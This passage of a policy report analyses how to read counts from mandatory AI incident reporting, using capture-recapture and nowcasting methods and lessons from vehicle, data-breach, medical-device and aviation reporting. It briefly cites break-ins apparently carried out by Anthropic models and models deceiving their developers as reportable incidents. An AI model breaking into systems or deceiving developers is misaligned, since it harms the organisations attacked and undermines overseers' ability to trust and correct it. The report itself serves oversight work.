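Suppose that an authority has eight official reports, that journalists and researchers know of 20 qualifying events, and that four events are on both lists. The official file contains four of the 20 public events, or 20%. If it contains the same share of all events, then its eight reports are 20% of the total:

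estimated total = 8 × 20 / 4 = 40

The two lists together contain 24 different events, so the estimate implies that 16 are on neither. The estimate is very uncertain because the overlap is so small. With three shared events instead of four, it would be 53, and with five it would be 32.

The calculation assumes that an event's appearance on one list does not affect its chance of being on the other. Publicity breaks this assumption when it prompts companies to report. Suppose there are 40 events, 20 of them public, and companies report 12 of the public ones but only four of the others. The authority has 16 reports, 12 of which are on the public list. The estimate is 16 × 20 / 12, or about 27, which is a third too low. This makes the official file look 60% complete when it is 40% complete.

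AI companies do react to publicity in this way. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic's July review. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything, so without the disclosure the break-ins might not have appeared on either list.

Severity creates a similar problem, because serious events are more likely both to reach the press and to prompt a report. The estimate can instead be too high if journalists concentrate on incidents that companies have hidden, because fewer incidents will then appear in both sources.

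A better second list would come from a source that doesn't depend on publicity, such as an auditor who checks a random sample of each company's logs. The independent evaluator METR is investigating Anthropic's break-ins and has access to transcripts from outside the period of the break-ins. If an investigator with that kind of access recorded every qualifying event in a random sample of transcripts, the authority could check how many it already had on file.

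The authority would have to do the matching itself, since outsiders cannot see individual reports. It would also need enough publicly known events that clearly qualify to compare with the official file. Without any such events, the method may not work at all in California at first.

### Late reports and the false recent decline

Some incidents reach an authority months or years after they happen, usually because the company discovered them late. If the authority counts incidents by the year in which they occurred, the latest year will look better than it was. Suppose that companies eventually report 40 incidents for every year. The authority learns of 60% of them in the same year, another 30% a year later and the last 10% the year after that. At the end of 2029, its records would look like this:

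| Year of incident | In the records | Share expected so far | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 40 | 100% | 40 |
| 2028 | 36 | 90% | 40 |
| 2029 | 24 | 60% | 40 |

The uncorrected figures show a 40% fall in two years, although nothing has changed. To correct them, the authority measures how quickly reports arrived for earlier years and divides each recent count by the share of reports expected to have arrived by now. Epidemiologists call this nowcasting.

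Dividing the count by 60% enlarges the effect of chance along with the count, and it can't correct a count of zero. Delays also vary by type of incident. Abraham and colleagues calculated a mean delay of 170 days for self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, while the median for deepfake incidents since 2021 was one day. A single correction for all AI incidents would therefore be wrong for both types.

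Faster detection can also look like a rise in incidents. If companies improved their monitoring in 2029 and reported 80% of that year's 40 incidents by the end of the year, the records would contain 32. An authority that still divided by the earlier share of 60% would publish 53 instead of 40. It should therefore recalculate reporting delays regularly and publish the uncorrected figure next to the corrected one.

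California's annual report will probably have the opposite distortion, a false rise, because it counts incidents by when Cal OES reviewed them. These totals need no later correction, but the first one includes no late reports from earlier years. If companies report only incidents that occurred after the law took effect, and reports arrive at the pace in the example, the first three totals would rise from 24 to 36 to 40 even though the same number of incidents occurred each year. Cal OES could prevent this by also publishing incidents by year of occurrence, since its form already asks for the date.

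### Three possible first reports from California

The first Cal OES report may contain little more than a total. The table shows what could be inferred from a total of 0, 3 or 40 if incidents are independent. For the change from the first year to the second, it uses the same two-sided 5% test as before.

| First total | Range for the expected number of reports (95%) | Second total needed to show a rise | Second total needed to show a fall |
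|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Up to 3 | 6 or more | Impossible |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 | 12 or more | Impossible |
| 40 | 29 to 54 | 61 or more | 23 or fewer |

A total of zero reports would be unsurprising under California's narrow definition. It would suggest that companies were not reading the law broadly and filing many reports. It would not show that frontier models had caused no serious failures in 2026, or that companies had reported everything they should. A second year with zero reports would reduce the upper limit on the rate to about 1.5 reports a year, but companies could still be failing to detect or report incidents.

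If the total were three, and the reports came from developers rather than members of the public, readers would learn that companies do sometimes file, which would be worth knowing about an untested law. They could not say whether three is many or few without knowing how much AI activity the reports cover. They also could not use three as a baseline for improvement, because even a fall to zero would happen by chance one time in eight if the rate had stayed the same.

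A first total of forty reports would be a surprise, and the first thing to check would be how Cal OES had counted them. The total might include many reports of the same fault, or companies might be reporting every case of a model deceiving its developer, however minor. One developer with unusually good monitoring might have filed most of the reports. A high first total would therefore not show that frontier AI had become dangerous, and a newspaper that ranked California's developers by their number of reports could punish the most careful one.

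But 40 incidents would be enough to start measuring a trend. Suppose the second report also contained 40 incidents, under the same definition, but developers' agent hours had doubled. Reported incidents per agent hour would have halved, and allowing for chance, the true fall would be between 20% and 69%. If audits showed that companies were detecting and reporting at least as large a share of incidents as before, analysts could conclude that the agents were probably failing less often per hour, even without knowing exactly how many incidents companies had missed.

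## What happened to trends in older reporting systems

Regulators in other fields have collected mandatory incident reports for years, but most of their counts are hard to read as trends. US crash reports for automated vehicles are the closest precedent for AI incident reports, because they cover AI products. EU notices of personal-data breaches go to national authorities, as most reports on high-risk AI systems will. Late and hidden records have distorted trends in US medical-device reports, while US aviation has produced widely trusted accident rates.

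### Crash reports for automated vehicles

In June 2021, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), issued a Standing General Order requiring carmakers and operators to report certain crashes in which an automated system was in use during the 30 seconds before impact. The order covers automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, which aim to do all the driving under at least some conditions. It also covers Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed but requires a human to watch the road at all times.

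NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) is stricter than California's AI law. It carries fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. A company must report an alleged crash even if it has not verified the facts. The order names 106 companies, far more than the number that train frontier models.

NHTSA publishes more than any AI authority has promised to. It releases a row of data for each report, with the company, vehicle model and month of the crash, and updates the files monthly. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page that hosts the files, explains that an identifier links reports about the same crash. AI reports lack a shared identifier of this kind.

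Companies can claim confidentiality for only three fields: the version of the automation system, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written description of the crash. Consumer Reports (2026), a non-profit that tests products, objects that the description of a crash on a public road should rarely be secret. The version may matter more for trends, because without it outsiders can't tell whether crashes became rarer after an update.

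### Three amendments in four years

NHTSA amended the order in August 2021, May 2023 and June 2025, so no previous version lasted much longer than two years. The 2025 amendment changed the data in at least five ways.

| Rule | Before 16 June 2025 | Since then | Effect on the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 crash in which a tow-away is the only trigger | Reportable | Not reportable | Fewer crashes |
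| Minor property damage in a crash with an automated driving system | No damage threshold | Excluded at $1,000 or less, unless the vehicle struck something or was the only one involved | Fewer crashes |
| Two companies responsible for the same vehicle | Both report | Usually one reports | Fewer reports of the same crashes |
| Deadline for deaths, hospital cases and collisions with pedestrians or cyclists | One day | Five days | Slower reports |
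| Month without a reportable crash | Company confirms this in a report | No report | Silence becomes ambiguous |

The last change saved companies work and probably did little to hinder NHTSA's defect investigators. But reports of zero crashes are useful for measuring trends, because they distinguish companies that had no crashes from those that forgot to file. California's SB 53 also does not require AI developers to confirm that they had no incidents.

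NHTSA keeps the reports from before and after 16 June 2025 in separate files, so readers can at least see where the reporting rules changed. Analysts can try to make the two periods comparable by removing older crashes that would no longer qualify. They can't instead add the newer minor crashes that the amendment excluded, because companies no longer have to report them.

Reporting can also change before an amendment takes effect. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2023) explains that the second amendment, effective 15 May 2023, formalised several requirements that companies already had to follow in practice and included changes that NHTSA had informally agreed to. Some companies may therefore have changed their reporting before that date, so an analyst who marks the break in the trend at May 2023 could place it too late.

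Commenters proposed more changes in 2026, and NHTSA rejected them for now. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) gives comparability with earlier trends as one reason for keeping the 30-second rule. The agency also declined to add near misses because reporting them would increase the burden on companies.

### Why one carmaker filed 85% of the reports

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents, counted the Level 2 reports from July 2021 to December 2025. Tesla filed 2,439, or about 85% of the total. The next two carmakers filed 99 and 60, and 17 others filed 31 or fewer each. Someone who took these counts at face value would conclude that Tesla's driver assistance is many times more dangerous than any other carmaker's.

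Much of the difference comes from how companies learn about crashes. 83% of Tesla's reports came from telematics, the data that cars transmit to their maker. Ford's telematics did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed, so Ford relied mainly on drivers and other people to tell it about crashes.

The NTSB found that this worked badly when it investigated two fatal crashes from early 2024. The crashes killed three people, and both involved Fords using BlueCruise, the company's hands-free system. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later from a post on an online forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when NTSB investigators contacted the company.

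An authority can know about a death without knowing whether an AI system was involved. The police knew about both crashes immediately, but they could not tell from the vehicles alone whether BlueCruise was on, and the NTSB needed Ford's help to find out. Similarly, if a patient died after a doctor followed bad advice from an AI system, the hospital would have a record of the death but might not have one of the system's part in it.

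The NTSB concluded that companies probably under-report Level 2 crashes. It noted that 54% of 2023 models from a group of major carmakers, not including Tesla, came with automated lane centering. Many cars from companies with very few reports could therefore have been using Level 2 systems.

Detection does not explain the whole gap. Without the reports that came from its telematics, Tesla would still have about 415, four times as many as the next carmaker's full total. This is a crude test, and it probably understates Tesla's total, because Tesla would have learned of some of the excluded crashes in other ways. The remaining difference could come from more cars, more miles with the system switched on or a higher crash rate, but the data collected under the order are not enough to separate these.

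Ford's own reports are no easier to interpret over time. It filed 17 in the 35 months to May 2024 and 18 in the next 19 months, so its monthly rate nearly doubled. More drivers may have been using BlueCruise, or Ford may have searched harder for crashes after the investigation. The rules also became narrower during the last six months, which should have reduced the count. The public total can also change. At the end of 2025, NHTSA's website showed 31 Ford reports while its data files showed 35, probably because the agency had decided some crashes did not qualify.

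Comparing published industry totals can also mislead. The NTSB's figures imply about 2,900 Level 2 reports in four and a half years, or roughly 640 a year. In May 2026, NHTSA estimated that it would receive 3,704 a year, nearly six times as many. But NHTSA made this estimate to calculate the order's paperwork burden, and it included projected growth in use. NHTSA adds that the estimate is consistent with the number of reports under the 2025 rules, so there may have been a real surge, or the two agencies may have counted differently. Counting the crashes in the monthly files is a better way to measure the trend than comparing the two figures.

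### Two ways to improve detection

A carmaker's duty to report begins when it has "notice" of a crash. Consumer Reports argues that companies can avoid the duty by not collecting the relevant data, even while they use other vehicle data to develop their products. It wants NHTSA to require companies to identify and report crashes if they are technically able to monitor their vehicles.

NHTSA replied to such criticism that its definition of notice already covers information from any source and in any form. That is true, but it does not answer the objection, because the definition applies only to information a company has, and Consumer Reports is concerned about information that companies do not look for.

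The Consumer Reports proposal makes a company's duty depend on its technical ability to monitor, which gives the company a reason not to develop that ability. The NTSB's recommendation avoids this problem by asking NHTSA to require all new cars with Level 2 systems to have telematics that detect reportable crashes. But these cars would take years to replace older ones, and reports would rise throughout that time even if driving became no more dangerous.

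AI laws have the same gap, because their deadlines also depend on when a company learns of an incident. The equivalent of the NTSB's solution would be a minimum standard for monitoring, with an effective date so that analysts could mark the break in the trend.

### The missing mileage

NHTSA does not collect data on how many vehicles each company has on the road or how far they travel. It describes its crash-reporting order as an early-warning mechanism and says the order is not currently designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. Its investigators can ask a company for mileage if a particular crash worries them, which may be enough to find a defect but does not help anyone calculate a national crash rate.

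The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, complains that the data lack context about vehicles and miles and cannot support valid statistical comparisons. The criticism is correct, though carmakers could address part of it by publishing their mileage.

The NTSB, which investigates accidents, had recommended that NHTSA require companies to report the miles their vehicles travel with automation switched on (NTSB, 2026). It has now closed the recommendation, recording NHTSA's response as unacceptable. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving* reported that NHTSA planned to propose a rule making its crash-reporting order permanent. The order was then due to expire in April 2026. In May 2026, NHTSA was still planning the rule. It said that a proposal might let the public comment on the order's scope, which would be a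 chance to ask for mileage again.

Analysts can partly fill the gap for self-driving cars with California's mileage data, which Virginia's transport department (VDOT) mentioned in its comments to NHTSA. No comparable public record exists for Level 2 cars, most of which belong to private drivers across the country.

The crash reports also contain little information about whether companies are fixing faults faster. NHTSA tracks software updates and other safety repairs in separate, public recall records. An analyst could connect a group of crashes to a later recall and measure the time between them. The public crash files give only the month of each crash, but that is precise enough for repairs that take a year.

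### Data-breach notices in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives the EU a single definition of a personal data breach. An organisation must notify the responsible authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. Because the definition and deadline are the same across the EU, figures from different countries should be comparable.

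The best-known annual figures come from the law firm DLA Piper, whose *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026), the eighth in a series, combines information from national authorities and other contributors. According to TechRadar's *EU issued over €1.2bn in GDPR fines in 2025*, notifications averaged more than 400 a day for the first time, which would be at least 146,000 a year. Chance would typically change a total of that size by less than 0.3%, so it causes very little of the difficulty here that it causes in interpreting three AI incidents.

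The cause of the rise is still uncertain. DLA Piper thinks geopolitical tensions, new technologies for attackers and new laws with their own reporting duties all probably contributed. The tensions and technologies would have caused more breaches. The new laws could increase notifications without any increase in breaches, because a company that sets up a procedure for one law will probably catch more cases that fall under another. The total number of notifications doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

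The differences between countries are a bigger warning for the AI Act. Notification rates per head vary widely across the EU, and several explanations are plausible. Organisations and authorities may disagree about when a breach is "unlikely" to put anyone at risk. Some authorities may be easier to deal with, or more likely to punish a company that doesn't report a breach. Countries also differ in how much personal data their organisations hold.

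Where companies are based also distorts the figures. A company that operates in several member states generally notifies the authority in the country of its main establishment, so one breach that affects people across Europe can appear in a single country's count. Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, which helps explain why Ireland issues so many of the largest fines, including one of €530 million against TikTok in 2025. A high number of notifications per head in Ireland would therefore be poor evidence that Irish people suffer more breaches.

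This kind of distortion is easy to detect, because dividing the national totals by population gives rates that are implausibly far apart, but it is much harder to correct. To look for the cause, authorities could give privacy officers in every country the same 200 breach descriptions and ask which ones they would report. If the officers' answers differed as much as the national rates, interpretation would be the likely explanation. If the officers agreed, researchers would have to look at detection, enforcement and where companies are based.

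The AI Act may produce even larger differences, because "large scale" leaves more room for interpretation than a risk to one person's rights.

### Late and hidden reports on medical devices

Medical device manufacturers must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, usually within 30 days. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE. Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events Were Submitted Past Regulatory* describes these reports as the most common source of information for the FDA's device safety communications.

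In *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025) examined more than four million initial reports from September 2019 to December 2022. For over a million of them, the records did not show that the manufacturer had met the deadline. More than 400,000 arrived over six months after the manufacturer had heard about the event.

Some coverage made the delays sound more common than they were. TechTarget's *Medical device report delays raise safety concerns* wrote that manufacturers submitted nearly a third of reports late. But Schneider (2025) makes clear in *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* that this share includes reports with missing or invalid dates. HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* (2025) puts the share that arrived after more than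 180 days at 9.1%. Since those reports made up over two thirds of all late reports, no more than about 14% of the total were demonstrably late. Roughly half of the reports that TechTarget described as late had unusable dates.

Everhart and colleagues could measure the delays because the records contain both the date the manufacturer learned of an event and the date the FDA received the report. Nobody could repeat the study with California's AI records unless companies volunteered the date of discovery. Even with a field for that date, many reports will be useless for this purpose unless the field is compulsory and an automatic check rejects impossible entries.

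Nowcasting can correct for late reports that have valid dates. But three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for 54.8% of the late reports. If one of those manufacturers cleared a backlog, the latest figures could jump, and an industry-wide average correction would be wrong for nearly every manufacturer. MAUDE names manufacturers and devices, so researchers can handle the worst cases separately, but readers of California's anonymised AI report will not be able to.

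Dates provide no information about events that manufacturers never report. Healthcare Purchasing News mentions earlier evidence that some manufacturers had withheld reports for years after the deadline. According to an editorial quoted in BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025), MAUDE can be a useful addition to active surveillance, the practice of searching data from routine health care for signs of harm. Active surveillance finds events whether or not manufacturers report them. Checking random samples of an AI company's logs would be a similar way to find unreported AI incidents.

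Until 2019, the FDA also let some manufacturers report well-known problems in periodic summaries, which it kept out of public view. It ended the programme that year after press coverage and released the old records. Before then, an analyst using only the public database could have concluded that a device caused few problems when the FDA's own files contained thousands of reports about it. Once manufacturers had to file those events individually, the public count could rise even if the devices hadn't changed.

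Releasing the old records made it possible to correct much of the earlier series. The EU's Code of Practice allows grouped reports, which could hide AI incidents in the same way unless the AI Office publishes the number of incidents in each report.

### Why aviation accident rates are more reliable

Congress requires the NTSB to investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States. An airline must notify the agency of an accident, but the airline's account does not determine how the accident is recorded in the statistics. Investigators examine the wreckage and flight recorders and interview witnesses, and they can correct a first report that was incomplete or wrong.

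The definition of an accident also leaves little to the airline's judgement. It depends mainly on whether someone was killed or seriously injured, or whether the aircraft was substantially damaged, and these criteria have stayed much the same for decades. Airlines separately report their flight hours and departures, so the NTSB can publish accident rates.

These conditions are easier to meet in aviation than elsewhere. An airliner can't crash without many people noticing, and there are few enough accidents for one agency to investigate them all. Less serious events are harder to count even in aviation. Pilots' confidential reports to NASA contain a lot of information about near misses, but they are voluntary, so a rise in the number of reports may only mean that more pilots chose to submit them.

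| System | Main distortion | How people discovered it | Can analysts correct it? | Lesson for AI reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 crash reports | Carmakers detect crashes unequally | NTSB investigated two fatal crashes | Not for crashes that nobody detected | Set a minimum standard for monitoring |
| Crash reports for automated driving systems | No national mileage; changing thresholds | NHTSA's own warnings | Partly, with California's mileage | Collect exposure from the first year |
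| EU data-breach notices | Countries differ in practice | Comparison of national rates | Not from totals alone | Test whether authorities classify the same cases alike |
| Medical device reports | Late reports and unusable dates | Researchers compared dates in the records | Yes, where the dates are valid | Make the date of discovery compulsory |
| Medical device summaries | Events missing from public data | Press coverage | Largely, after the FDA released the records | Publish the number of events in each summary |

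### Where AI differs

AI models change much faster than cars or medical devices. Ford filed 35 Level 2 reports in four and a half years. An AI developer that reported at the same pace and replaced its model every six months would file about four reports per model, which is too few to judge any of them. Cars also stay on the road after the maker stops selling them, so evidence about a car model continues to accumulate. AI incident counts will therefore be more useful for following a company or the whole industry than for comparing successive models.

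Because there are few frontier developers, one company could determine the trend in an industry total. Tesla dominates NHTSA's Level 2 figures even though the agency's order covers 106 companies. If Tesla's reports fell by a fifth and every other carmaker's doubled, the total would still fall by about 2%. Readers could see this in the vehicle data because NHTSA names the companies, but in California's anonymised AI report the same pattern would look like a slight improvement across the industry.

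AI failures also leave less physical evidence. After a car crash, investigators can see whether an airbag deployed, and the police, a hospital or an insurer will often have a record of the crash. If a model deceives its developer, the only trace may be in logs that the developer controls. Computer break-ins are an exception because the victim may have its own logs, and outside investigations like the NTSB's would be easiest to set up for these AI incidents.

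AI developers that run models on their own servers have an advantage over most carmakers. Every request passes through their systems, so they could in principle detect failures as well as Tesla detects crashes. But having data is not enough. Ford was collecting plenty of telematics data when it missed the two fatal crashes, and Anthropic's first search of its test records missed a break-in. Developers whose models people download and run on their own computers usually receive no data at all, so they are in a worse position than Ford.
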